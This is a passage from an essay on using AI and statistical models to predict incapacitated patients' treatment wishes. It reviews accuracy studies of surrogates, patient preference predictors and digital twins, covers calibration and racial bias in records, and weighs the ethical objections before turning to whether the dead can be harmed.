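The partners' score also understates how accurate they were when they gave an answer, because they could say they didn't know. In Meier and colleagues' study, 27.3% of partners were wrong about CPR. If 58% were right, about 15% didn't know, and about 68% of those who gave an answer were right (58 ÷ 85). This estimate is rough because it combines figures from slightly different groups of couples, but it suggests that much of the software's lead came from answering every question. It is also useful for a doctor to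 learn that a partner doesn't know the patient's wishes.

According to the podcast, demographic facts such as age and sex predicted people's wishes better than values or medical history. That fits what Vilpert and colleagues found when they compared otherwise similar people. Women were 11 percentage points less likely than men to want CPR, and people over 75 were 20 points less likely than those aged 58 to 64. Italian speakers were 25 points more likely to want it than German speakers.

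A model trained on these answers will also learn people's mistakes, such as the Swiss respondents' overestimate of the chance of surviving CPR. Even if it predicted the answers perfectly, it would be predicting what people wanted before anyone had explained the treatment to them.

### Predictions based on the person's own choices

Ethicists who object to predicting a patient's wishes from her demographic group usually want the prediction to be based on her own choices. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 was given some of a patient's choices between two treatments and predicted others. It was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In a separate experiment, accuracy was 53% after five sample choices and 64% after ten, and then levelled off.

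*Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which appears to describe the same project, reports that the choices came from 50 synthetic patients generated from real answers to a cancer-care survey. Each "answered" 48 questions about treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues add that earlier results of about 70% came from data in which patients' preferences were much alike. They leave open whether a language model can detect the differences between patients that a personal predictor is meant to capture.

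*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could use 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney to predict that person's other decisions. The examples produced little or no consistent improvement in the models' predictions. A small neural network trained separately on each person's 20 decisions reached 82.4% accuracy, or 76.1% when people could also say they were undecided, which shows that the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use. A hospital with a list of a patient's past choices might therefore make better predictions with a simple statistical model than with a chatbot given the same list.

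In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues reported the most encouraging medical result so far. They built a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) that learns from a patient's answers to dilemmas, and tested it with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. The system correctly predicted 81.7% of the patients' answers, while the surrogates correctly predicted 55.0%. When the surrogates could see the system's predictions, their accuracy rose only to 61.7%.

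These percentages are consistent with 60 predictions, five for each patient, of which the system got 49 right and the unaided surrogates 33. Seeing the system's predictions raised the surrogates' total to 37, only a quarter of the improvement they would have made by copying the system. They may have trusted their own memories more, and they had no long record of the system's successes. With 12 pairs, the four extra correct answers could have come from one or two families.

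If the result holds up in a larger trial, it is a serious problem for anyone who wants the AI only to advise. The widow's son could see an accurate estimate, disagree with it and keep to his own judgment. A hospital that reported its software's accuracy would then be reporting the wrong number, because the patient's care depends on how accurate the family is after seeing the software's estimate. Researchers should measure the accuracy of both the software and the families who use it.

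Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, report a higher figure, but it is weaker evidence. In four workshops in Singapore, 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained a GPT-4o agent to act as their proxy. They worked through five scenarios in which their hearts might stop, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with relatives arguing at the bedside. Participants and the agent agreed on 86.7% of the decisions, which would be 65 out of 75.

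In each round, the participant entered preferences on one screen and responded to the scenario on the next, so the agent was working from recent instructions, sometimes only minutes old. The participant also did not commit to an answer before seeing the agent's prediction. People tend to accept a reasonable answer that comes with a reasonable explanation, especially on a question they have never settled. In some of the 65 agreements, the agent may have helped form the preference it was supposed to predict.

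The scenarios also make a high score easier to get. Two had fairly good prognoses and three involved advanced decline, so a rule that accepted CPR in the first two and refused it in the others might also have agreed with most participants. Sim and colleagues were mainly studying what people want from such an agent, and their workshops suited that purpose well. But NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the web page of a Singapore project to develop the idea, already quotes the 86.7% as an early prototype result. A blind test with a constant-guess baseline would be much stronger evidence of accuracy.

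### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a language model given data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. Unlike the systems above, it is meant to answer questions on subjects the person has never discussed. If twins worked, a hospital could build one of the widow from whatever data she had left behind and ask it about feeding tubes, even if no one had ever asked her.

Supporters of the P4 often cite a study in which researchers interviewed over 1,000 people for two hours each and built an agent from each transcript. The agents scored about 85% on a large American social survey. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, use the study to argue that language models could learn medical preferences as well. However, because people don't always give the same answers when they take a survey twice, the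 85% is the agents' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers and their agents matched 68%, the score would be 85%.

Dividing the score by people's own consistency is fair, since no predictor can be expected to match answers that the person would change next week. But the ratio doesn't show how much of the score came from knowing the individual. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set out to measure that in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*.

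They used the twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and much else, which took them nearly two and a half hours on average. An earlier test of these twins had produced a ratio of 88%, slightly better than the interview agents. Peng and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes that they had registered in advance, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Each twin answered the same questions as its human, and so did models with less information:

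| What the model was given | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Random answers score quite well on this measure, and a model told nothing about the person scores nearly as well as a full twin. The 500 answers added 0.002 to the accuracy of a model that had only the demographic facts, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

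The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others tend to have twins that also give higher answers. It is about 0.20, higher than the demographic model's, so the personal data did help, but the correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare it with the correlation between height and intelligence.

The study of interview agents reported a much higher correlation, but Peng and colleagues explain that it compared each agent with its human across many questions, whereas they compared many twins with many humans on one question at a time. A twin that gives everybody 9 out of 10 for enjoying holidays and 2 for enjoying dental work would correlate well with almost anyone's answers across questions, even though it can't tell one person from another. Hospital staff usually have one question, such as whether to put in a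 feeding tube, and want to know how this patient differs from other people, so the correlation across people is the right one for them.

None of Peng and colleagues' 19 studies was about end-of-life care, and few of the personal questions had much to do with the new subjects. Their result is a reason to be cautious about extrapolation, but it doesn't rule out a predictor trained on similar decisions. Thiha and colleagues' system learned from dilemmas, the kidney network learned from other kidney decisions, and both scored above 80%. Together, these results suggest that twenty relevant answers predict a person's wishes better than five hundred irrelevant ones.

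Social media posts are an even less direct source, though several proposals for predictors rely on them. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models people's Facebook posts and asked them to complete a 60-question personality test as each person would. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the errors. The study tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral, which were already old by 2026, so newer models may well make better predictions from the same posts.

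AI systems can't infer a person's wishes from records that contain no evidence of them. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that imitating how a patient writes is a different task from predicting her medical choices. A model can be expected to predict those choices well if her records contain something that bears on the decision, such as remarks about treatment, risk or religion. The widow's remark about the nursing home is evidence of this kind. Ten years of her holiday photographs would probably add little, whichever model was used.

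### Unusual people and average scores

Predictors are most useful for patients whose wishes their doctors would not guess, but a system can have high average accuracy and still be wrong about nearly all of these patients. In one national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues used to build their rule, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that answer for everyone, so it is 75% accurate on that question but wrong about all of the other 330 or so people.

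Two predictors with the same average can also make very different mistakes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients would want CPR and 400 would refuse it:

| | Right about those who want CPR | Right about those who refuse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 426 of 600 (71%) | 284 of 400 (71%) | 71% |
| Predictor B | 560 of 600 (93%) | 150 of 400 (38%) | 71% |

If doctors followed predictor B, they would resuscitate 250 people against their wishes, compared with 116 under predictor A. But B would deny CPR to only 40 people who wanted it, compared with 174 under A. If wrongly denying CPR is three times as bad as wrongly giving it, B does less harm in total (370 units against 638), so it could still be the better choice. Most of B's harm would fall on people who would refuse CPR, however, and the 71% accuracy figure doesn't show this. Developers should report accuracy separately for patients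 who want a treatment and patients who don't.

In tests, digital twins' predictions also tended towards the average. Di Cursi and colleagues' models did best on people with average personalities. For people with very high or very low scores on a trait, the predictions often stayed near the centre, or were good at one end of the scale and poor at the other. Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers varied less than people's and relied on stereotypes.

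Average accuracy can also hide poor predictions for small groups. Only 48 of Vilpert and colleagues' 1,430 respondents lived in Italian-speaking Switzerland, where people were far more likely to want CPR and life-prolonging treatment. If a predictor that was 70% accurate overall got all 48 wrong, its average would fall by less than two and a half percentage points, but a hospital in that region would have good reason not to buy it.

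### Whether models act on a stated preference

An accurate prediction of a patient's wishes, or the patient's own statement of them, is of no use if the model that recommends treatment does not take it into account. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes an experiment on how clinical language models respond when a case includes a statement of what the patient wants.

The researchers started with 98,759 notes about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Community health workers, pharmacists and care coordinators had written the notes, so the cases come from ordinary care. Software flagged 69 notes in which the patient's preferences seemed to matter and turned them into 22 short cases, which a physician checked. The researchers used every combination of the factors they varied, so they could hold the medical facts fixed and see whether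 the preference changed the recommendation.

The initial run used far fewer cases, with one about cancer and one about heart disease in the first phase, and only one about heart disease in the second. These are enough to show whether a preference can change a model's advice in those cases, but too few to show how often clinical models ignore patients. A model might respond properly to a cancer patient who puts comfort first and still recommend a feeding tube for someone who has refused one.

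*Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* covers more cases, though the patients were simulated. A language model read 50 scenarios along with the patient's documented values, and three experts scored its recommendations out of 5. The average scores were 3.92 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. The difference is small and rests on three people's judgement, but it raises the concern that the model is somewhat better at recommending sensible treatment than at reflecting the patient's values. In six scenarios, the software also failed to correctly identify the treatment in question.

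Scores were highest when the patient's values were given as a short free-text narrative. A hospital could easily act on this by asking every patient for a paragraph in her own words about what matters to her and putting it where both the doctors and the model will see it. As a simple test, the model's designers could then reverse the paragraph's meaning and check that the recommendation changes.

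### What hypothetical answers can't validate

Almost every measure of how accurately relatives or software predict a person's wishes relies on a healthy, or at least competent, person answering questions about an imagined illness. That person is not in pain or afraid, and can take as long as they like to answer. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises existing models for leaving out the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, and uses severe brain injury as its example. In the days after a real stroke, the patient's prognosis may change and doctors may disagree about it, but a survey question that begins "Imagine you have had a stroke" leaves this out.

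Nobody can check a prediction by asking a patient who is incapacitated. Earp and colleagues, who proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4) and want to build it, acknowledge this. There may be no record of what the patient wanted. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she can never say whether they were right. If she recovers, she may have changed, and her answer then may differ from the one she would have given before. Earp and colleagues add that the same difficulty affects relatives and every other method, so it is no reason to prefer a relative's guess to a computer's.

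According to *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of research relevant to these predictors, interviewing survivors also introduces hindsight bias, and only a minority of patients regret their treatment. Someone who is alive and fairly well is likely to be glad to have been treated, even if they would have refused it beforehand. A useless model that recommended treatment for everyone would therefore look accurate if researchers checked it only against survivors.

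A project at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle faces this limit. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, a news feature, reports that its lead researcher can verify the models' predictions only for patients who survive and can later say whether the model chose correctly. The project aims to predict preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time. For the Swiss question about CPR, answering "yes" for everyone would come close to that target, so the project will need to report how accurate it would be to guess the same answer for all of its own patients.

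Earp and colleagues suggest a better test using people who are about to lose capacity. Before a major heart operation, for example, researchers could build a predictor from a patient's older records and ask her what she would want if she could not be weaned off the ventilator. They could ask again after she recovered. Her first answer would still be hypothetical, but she would give it a day before it might matter, with a real diagnosis and a surgeon's estimate of the risks. Comparing the two answers would show how far the experience had changed her mind. Relatives should also predict her answers, so that their accuracy can be compared fairly with the software's.

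### What calibration would add

The headline results so far are all accuracy, agreement or correlation figures, but a doctor using the threshold from the ventilator case needs a probability and needs to know whether to trust it. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens, so that among patients it gives a 70% chance of refusing, about 70% would refuse.

Two calibrated models can differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients would refuse long-term ventilation, and wrongly withholding it is three times as bad as wrongly giving it. Ventilation should then be withheld only if the probability that the patient would refuse it is above 75%.

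- The first model gives everyone a 60% chance of refusing. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody reaches the threshold, so doctors treat all 1,000 patients. They treat 600 of them against their wishes, which counts as 600 units of harm.
- The second model gives 500 patients a 90% chance and the other 500 a 30% chance, and is right about both groups. Doctors withhold ventilation from the first 500, of whom 50 wanted it (150 units), and treat the others, of whom 150 did not (150 units). The total is 300.

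The second model halves the harm because it separates patients who want different things. Suppose a third model also gives the first group a 90% chance of refusing ventilation, but only 70% of them would refuse. Doctors would withhold ventilation from 150 people who wanted it, causing 450 units of harm, whereas treating the whole group would have caused 350. The model's overconfidence would not show in its accuracy score, because its yes-or-no predictions for that group would still be 70% accurate, about as good as the best published result for CPR.

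Checking calibration takes many more people than studies of the personal predictors have included. If researchers had 60 patients whom a model gave a 70% chance of refusing, the share who actually refused could easily be 12 points too high or too low by chance. Estimating that share to within 3 points would take about 900 patients with the same predicted probability. Researchers would need even more to check whether 70% means the same for Italian speakers, or for devout patients, as for everyone else. The Swiss survey is large enough to begin these checks, unlike a workshop with 15 people.

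Developers could also have a calibrated model give no estimate for some patients, just as the Swiss partners declined to answer. It would instead report that the patient is too close to the threshold, or too unlike the people in its training data, for an estimate to help. Accuracy on the remaining patients should rise, and doctors would know when to focus on finding a relative or an old letter.

Even so, researchers would be calibrating the model against answers about imagined cases. If people who say they would refuse a ventilator often accept one when they need it, a model that is perfectly calibrated on the survey will be overconfident about real decisions. The heart-surgery test could measure that gap for people who recover. In the widow's case, the doctor should at least ask how often the model was right about other patients to whom it gave 70%. If nobody has checked, he should treat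 the number as a rough opinion.

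## Does an accurate prediction have any authority to speak for the person?

Suppose researchers had tested the hospital's model on thousands of patients and found its percentages reliable. The widow's son could accept their results and still ask why the model's prediction should count at all in a decision about his mother. A more accurate model gives a better guess about what she would choose, but ethicists disagree about whether it gives other people a stronger moral reason to act on that guess.

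### Rid and Wendler's argument

Annette Rid and David Wendler thought accuracy mattered morally. Their case for the patient preference predictor (PPP) starts from the idea that doctors respect a patient who can no longer decide by treating her as she would have chosen. Relatives are supposed to work out what she would have chosen, but they are often wrong. People's treatment preferences are correlated with age, sex, religion, education and other traits, so a statistical model could estimate them. Rid and Wendler argue that if using the model makes a patient more likely to get the treatment she would have chosen, then using it respects her more than not using it.

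Rid and Wendler also hoped to spare relatives some distress. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which a third of people who made decisions for a relative in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Among those who made end-of-life decisions, the share was nearly 82%. A predictor could also help patients who have no relatives, whose doctors would otherwise have to guess.

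According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler claimed only that a PPP would do at least as well as relatives for an "average person", and they kept a role for the surrogate. But in 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues had already raised the possibility of replacing surrogates with a predictor, and nothing in the argument from accuracy rules that out. If all that matters is giving the widow the treatment she would have chosen, and the model identifies it better than her children do, they are useful only as sources of data. Most critics think the argument goes wrong before it reaches this conclusion, though they disagree about where.

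### Judging a patient by her group

The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin objected that facts about a group are the wrong kind of reason for a decision about an individual. Sharadin compared the PPP to what lawyers call *naked statistical evidence*. In the standard example, a blue bus runs someone over, and one company owns 99% of the blue buses in town. Many legal scholars think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on that figure alone, although civil cases normally require only that a claim be more likely than not. The figure isn't evidence of how the company trained its drivers or what happened that day. Similarly, a patient can form and revise her preferences for her own reasons, but predicting them from only her age and education treats them as if her group had fixed them.

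Sharadin adds a comparison with criminal sentencing in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*. A judge shouldn't give someone a longer sentence because people of the same race reoffend more often. Sharadin thinks doctors deciding about resuscitation should likewise consider only what disposes this patient to want it or not.

Defenders of the PPP reply that it uses a trait as evidence and doesn't assume that the trait causes or determines anyone's choice. They also point out that a court has a default, which is that the bus company is not liable until somebody proves it is. The widow's doctors have to do something, and neither the tube nor comfort care is the obvious choice when nobody knows what she wants. The sentencing comparison is also weak because a longer sentence harms the offender for other people's benefit, while the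 prediction is meant to get the patient what she wants.

These replies succeed when there is no other evidence. If a patient arrives without relatives or records, her doctors will probably generalise from the patients they remember, who are also a group, but a badly sampled one. The objection is much stronger when evidence about the patient herself exists and nobody looks for it. A hospital that followed what most women like the widow want could give her the wrong treatment even if she had clearly told her family what she wanted.

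### Predicting a choice and making one

A doctor who is 99% sure that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask her, because even a correct guess does not give permission the way her "yes" does. Similarly, Annoni argues in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* that giving patients who have lost capacity the right treatment is not the same as respecting their autonomy. On Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's account, which Funer and Hempeler adopt, an advance directive is more than good evidence of what the patient would choose, because signing it is itself a choice.

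This objection is correct, but it applies to relatives as well as software. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which reports a survey of German physicians, separates two ideas of autonomy. If autonomy means making one's own decisions, a predictor can't help an unconscious patient exercise it, and neither can her son. If it means that what happens to her fits her own preferences, either could help. The objection therefore gives the widow's doctors no reason to prefer her son's guess to the model's. Annoni doesn't reject predictors, and thinks they could be justified by honouring the patient's identity and relieving her relatives.

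The objection does show that a person's own decision should take priority over a prediction. If the widow had signed a refusal of tube feeding that clearly covered her situation, a predicted 95% chance that she would accept it would be a reason to check whether she had changed her mind, but not to ignore the refusal. In a 2025 reply that Funer and Hempeler quote, supporters of personalised prediction agreed that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences.

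A patient can also give a prediction authority by choosing in advance to rely on it. The relatives whom patients appoint predict no better than those the law assigns, but doctors still defer to the appointed relatives because the patient chose them. If the widow had written that her daughter should follow the hospital's model whenever the daughter was unsure, following it would carry out the widow's own decision. Her instruction would give even a moderately accurate model an authority that a much better model she had never heard of would lack.

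### The right answer without the reasons

A model may correctly predict that a patient would refuse a treatment, but base that prediction on facts she would not accept as reasons. John's example is an elderly, observant Catholic who would consider her faith, but not her age, a reason for a medical decision. A PPP would use both. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox raised a similar objection to language models, arguing that respecting a patient requires some understanding of the personal reasoning behind her preferences.

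In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) reply that this sets a double standard. If a daughter correctly reports what her mother said she wanted last week, nobody complains that the daughter doesn't know why. Many patients can't explain their own preferences when their doctors ask.

The reply is only partly convincing, because the daughter is passing on something her mother said. Her mother's words have some authority whether or not anyone understands them. When a model infers a preference that nobody ever stated, there are no such words to pass on, so its users need a reason more. Reasons also help when circumstances change. If doctors know that the widow hated the nursing home because of its locked doors, they can work out what she might think of a tube at home, which they could not do from a bare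 prediction about nursing homes.

The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether the predictor should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values, which is a harder question for its supporters. In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues choose the second. They say doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous drugs from an unconscious patient just because a morbid fear of needles would have made him refuse them while awake.

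That seems right about needles, but it weakens the argument from accuracy. Researchers test predictors by checking whether they match the answers people give. If the aim is to find the choice that fits someone's deeper values, a predictor could score badly because it corrects people's mistakes, or well because it copies them. Someone also has to decide which refusals come from phobias and which from convictions, and a hospital shouldn't leave that decision to the software.

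### Patients who don't want to be predicted

Some people would object to the method whatever it predicted. The philosopher Jakob Mainz pointed out that patients can have strong preferences about how others work out their wishes. A woman might accept that her social media posts would reveal her views on ventilators and still not want her doctors reading them.

Earp and colleagues answered in 2024 that patients should be able to decline the tool or exclude particular sources. This covers only patients who have been asked. For others, the proposal is that the model could also estimate a patient's preferences about the process, including how much she would want her family involved. That would help with many questions, but not with whether she would object to the model reading her messages, since it would have to read them to find out. When nobody knows whether she would object, a hospital could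 start with her medical records, which her doctors already consult, and require a stronger justification for opening her private correspondence.

### Personal prediction and Marchegiani's dilemma

The P4, the personalised version of the PPP, began as an answer to the objection about group statistics. Earp and colleagues' 2024 paper opens with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A PPP might indicate that most young women of her background would want it stopped. The P4 would be a language model *fine-tuned* (trained further) on her own emails, posts and health records, and it might indicate that she was an exception. The paper argues that such a model would probably be more accurate than a PPP, could answer a wider range of questions and would reflect her own values.

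In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin accepts for the sake of argument that a P4 avoids the problem of group statistics, but doubts that it would work. Earp and colleagues argued that because language models are built to predict, they should be able to predict medical preferences if given good enough data. Sharadin replies that models of the atmosphere are also built to predict, but no amount of data would enable them to predict whether someone wants a ventilator.

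Beatrice Marchegiani, an Oxford researcher, sets out a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. Marchegiani considers three versions of Alice's records:

- **Clear evidence.** A month before the crash, Alice told a close friend in a message that she could think of nothing worse than this condition. The P4 correctly says she would refuse life support. But her family could read the message itself and see when she wrote it, to whom and how seriously, all of which fine-tuning discards.
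- **No evidence.** Alice never wrote anything relevant. The P4 still gives an answer, drawn from patterns in its general training data. It has become a PPP, but her family can't tell, and they may trust it more because it sounds like her.
- **Mixed evidence.** For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that condemned withdrawing life support. Recently she told a friend that she had doubts, while repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. The P4 is likely to repeat the view that appears most often.

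Marchegiani proposes a *Patient Preference Retriever* instead. It would search Alice's records for passages related in meaning to the doctors' question and show them word for word, with dates, context and links to the originals. Her family and doctors would then weigh them. The drawback is less privacy, because the search could reveal an affair or a friend's secrets that a P4's prediction might only hint at. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial reviewer, bound by confidentiality, could check the results first.

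Earp and colleagues published their reply to critics in April 2026, a month before Marchegiani's paper, so it doesn't address her dilemma directly. It does answer Starke and Jox, who worried that a fine-tuned model could revert to the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem. Developers can choose how much of the model to retrain and how many times to train it on the patient's text, and they can only learn how well that works by testing. This is a fair answer when the patient's text contains relevant evidence, but when it doesn't, more training on the same text won't help.

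In the same reply, Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could give reasons people can check. It might cite a 1990 email in which the patient told a friend, whose father had lost the ability to communicate, that he would not want to be kept alive in that condition. But Marchegiani's retriever would find that email. A fine-tuned model that cited such an email without linking to it might have invented it.

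Marchegiani is right about the clearest cases, but the dilemma leaves out the many cases in between, where a patient's records contain many weak clues and none that settles the matter. The small neural networks in the kidney study predicted people's decisions well from 20 earlier ones, and most relatives probably couldn't do the same by reading the list. It is also impossible to separate personal evidence cleanly from population patterns. The ventilated man's remark about his neighbour counted as evidence only on the assumption that people who would refuse long-term ventilation say such things more often than people who would accept it. His sister relies on a similar assumption when she interprets the remark, though she would never quantify it.

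Retrieval also involves more interpretation than the retriever's description suggests. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, and a remark that faith is a big part of who she is as evidence for it. Both are weak evidence, because many organ donors would want intensive care and people of the same faith disagree about when to stop it. A tired family might count three items on each side and conclude that Alice was undecided.

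A hospital could combine the two tools by showing the family the original passages and then giving two estimates, one based only on facts such as age and diagnosis and one that adds the personal records. Suppose the widow's model gave 68% without her records and 70% with them. Her children would learn that the "personal" prediction was almost entirely a prediction about women like her. If the figures were 45% and 70%, they would know that something in the records had raised the estimate and could ask to see it. Giving both estimates would not solve Marchegiani's second problem, but it would let the family see it.

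### What patients and surrogates want

If permission matters as well as accuracy, it also matters whether people would give it. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) summarises the largest survey on the subject, in which Wendler and others asked 1,169 patients to imagine losing capacity in a car accident. Of these, 78.9% supported using a predictor and 15.2% opposed it.

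Most of the supporters wanted the predictor to have a limited role. About 54% of all respondents wanted their families to receive the prediction, 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and only 7% wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected. The question also assumed that the predictor would make surrogates more accurate, which nobody had yet shown. These patients were asked about a PPP, so their answers are poor evidence that they would let a P4 read their emails.

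Howard and colleagues report that most patients prefer a method that predicts their wishes more accurately to one that causes their families less stress. According to the 2024 paper by Earp and colleagues, only 21.8% still gave priority to family involvement when told that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Many people who want their family to decide may be assuming that their family knows what they want.

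Howard and colleagues also interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult within the past three years. Twenty had known the patient for at least 20 years. Twenty-one of the 26 supported the idea of a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. A woman who was deciding for her husband of over 60 years thought it might be reassuring to know "you're not alone in this mess". Others saw it as a starting point for their own thinking, or as useful for surrogates who, unlike them, didn't know the patient's wishes. Confident relatives are often wrong, so the people who declined it because they believed they knew the patient's wishes might have needed it.

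Twenty-four of the 26 said that the surrogate should decide whether to use the predictor, reasoning that surrogates have the responsibility and so should have the authority. Some feared that hospitals would otherwise use it to deny expensive care. According to the paper's summary, the five opponents all based their decisions on the patient's best interests, but in the quoted interviews they also gave other reasons, including a fear of discrimination. The participants were a small group of English speakers recruited through their relatives' clinicians, so the exact proportions mean little, but their near-unanimity on who should decide is hard to dismiss.

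Patients and surrogates disagree about whose preference should determine the method for finding out what the patient wants. The patient has the better claim, because a surrogate's authority exists to carry out the patient's wishes, including her wishes about how to find them out. A surrogate who distrusts the prediction tool can still make it useless. Thiha and colleagues' small trial suggested as much, since surrogates who saw accurate predictions mostly kept to their own answers. Howard and colleagues advise clinicians to raise the question while the patient can still answer, and to suggest that she consider another surrogate if she and her current one can't agree.

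### When records turn mistrust into preference

A predictor can also be fairer to some groups of patients than to others. Bias was a recurring objection in the 16 publications that Refolo and colleagues reviewed. It could arise, for example, from records of *do-not-resuscitate orders*, which tell hospital staff not to attempt CPR. Studies of American hospitals have often found that Black patients are less likely than white patients to have these orders. A model trained on hospital records would learn this difference and might treat it as a difference in what people want.

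Some of the difference between white and Black patients' orders may reflect what they want, since people's religious beliefs and experiences affect their wishes at the end of life and vary between groups. But an order also depends on whether a doctor raised the subject, explained it properly and wrote down the answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 of every 1,000 seriously ill patients in each group would refuse CPR after a good conversation. Doctors have that conversation with 80% of the white patients and 40% of the Black patients, and write an order for everyone who refuses.

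| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Would refuse CPR, per 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Had the conversation | 80% | 40% |
| Orders in the records | 320 | 160 |

The model would predict that Black patients are half as likely to refuse resuscitation. If researchers tested it against more records from the same hospitals, it would look perfectly calibrated for both groups. In use, it would lead doctors to resuscitate more Black patients against their wishes, and the new records would seem to confirm the prediction. The opposite error is more dangerous. If doctors pressured some patients to accept do-not-resuscitate orders, or wrote the orders without asking, the model would predict that similar patients prefer to die.

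Leaving race out of the model would not solve this, because a postcode or level of education can carry much of the same information. Surveying patients directly would remove the effect of missing conversations, but not the effect of mistrust. Howard and colleagues cite research in which African Americans preferred aggressive care at the end of life partly because they did not trust medical staff to take all measures to support them. These preferences were real, but they depended partly on how patients expected staff to treat them.

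If a Black woman has said that she wants every treatment because she thinks doctors give up too early on people like her, her doctors should follow that wish. She may well be right about them, and an AI that adjusted her answer to remove the effect of mistrust would give her another reason for mistrust. But the objection about group statistics largely applies when the model attributes the same wish to another Black woman who never expressed it. The model would be assuming that she had reacted to how doctors treated other people, when she might have trusted her own doctor completely.

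A P4 would not necessarily be fairer. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* cites research showing that large language models are trained on biased and culturally unrepresentative data. The less a patient has written, the more her prediction depends on that data. Someone who rarely writes emails, or whose doctors recorded little of what she said, would get a less personal prediction than a retired lawyer with forty years of correspondence, although both families would see the same label.

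Developers could reduce the problem by training models on what patients said after a proper conversation, recording whether an interpreter was present when one was needed, and treating a missing order as missing information. Howard and colleagues also suggest an independent board to oversee how a predictor is built and used. For an individual patient, doctors should ask whether the prediction would change if the model ignored her race and everything closely correlated with it. If it would, and her own words don't explain the difference, doctors have no good reason to think the difference reflects anything she wanted.

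## What changes when the person is dead or only absent?

If the widow dies, her children may also disagree about what to do with her organs, her house and twenty years of her email. Her doctors tried to work out what she wanted partly because the result would affect her. Once she is dead, nothing anyone does can comfort or hurt her, so her children may wonder whether her wishes still matter. The wishes of someone who is only absent clearly do matter, and that person will come home and find out what others did on their behalf.

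### Can anyone harm the dead?

Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us, because while we exist we are not dead, and once we are dead we no longer exist. The same reasoning applies to whatever happens after we die. *The interests of the dead* describes a modern version of the argument by the philosopher Ernest Partridge, who argued in 1981 that an interest needs somebody to have it. On his view, the dead have no interests, so the living can owe them nothing. He thought it absurd to say, "We owe X to P, and there is no P."

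Joel Feinberg replied that some interests survive a person's death, as the debts and claims of an estate do. But debts survive because living creditors can collect them and living heirs can pay them, which weakens the comparison. Feinberg at first held that the victim of a harm after death was the interest itself, detached from its dead owner, which is hard to make sense of. He later adopted George Pitcher's better answer, that the victim is the person who was once alive.

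Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, imagines spending a lifetime on a philosophical masterpiece that is destroyed before anyone reads it. On Pitcher's view, the destruction makes it true that the author was working for nothing all along, without causing any change in the past. Pitcher pointed out that if the world ended during the next presidency, the current president would already be the second-to-last, though nothing about him today would be different.

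Thomas Nagel made a similar argument about a man whom disease has reduced to the mental state of a child. He may be quite happy, but something terrible has happened to the man he used to be. Franchitti explains that Nagel also thought posthumous events harm the earlier person. Dworkin took much the same view of Margo.

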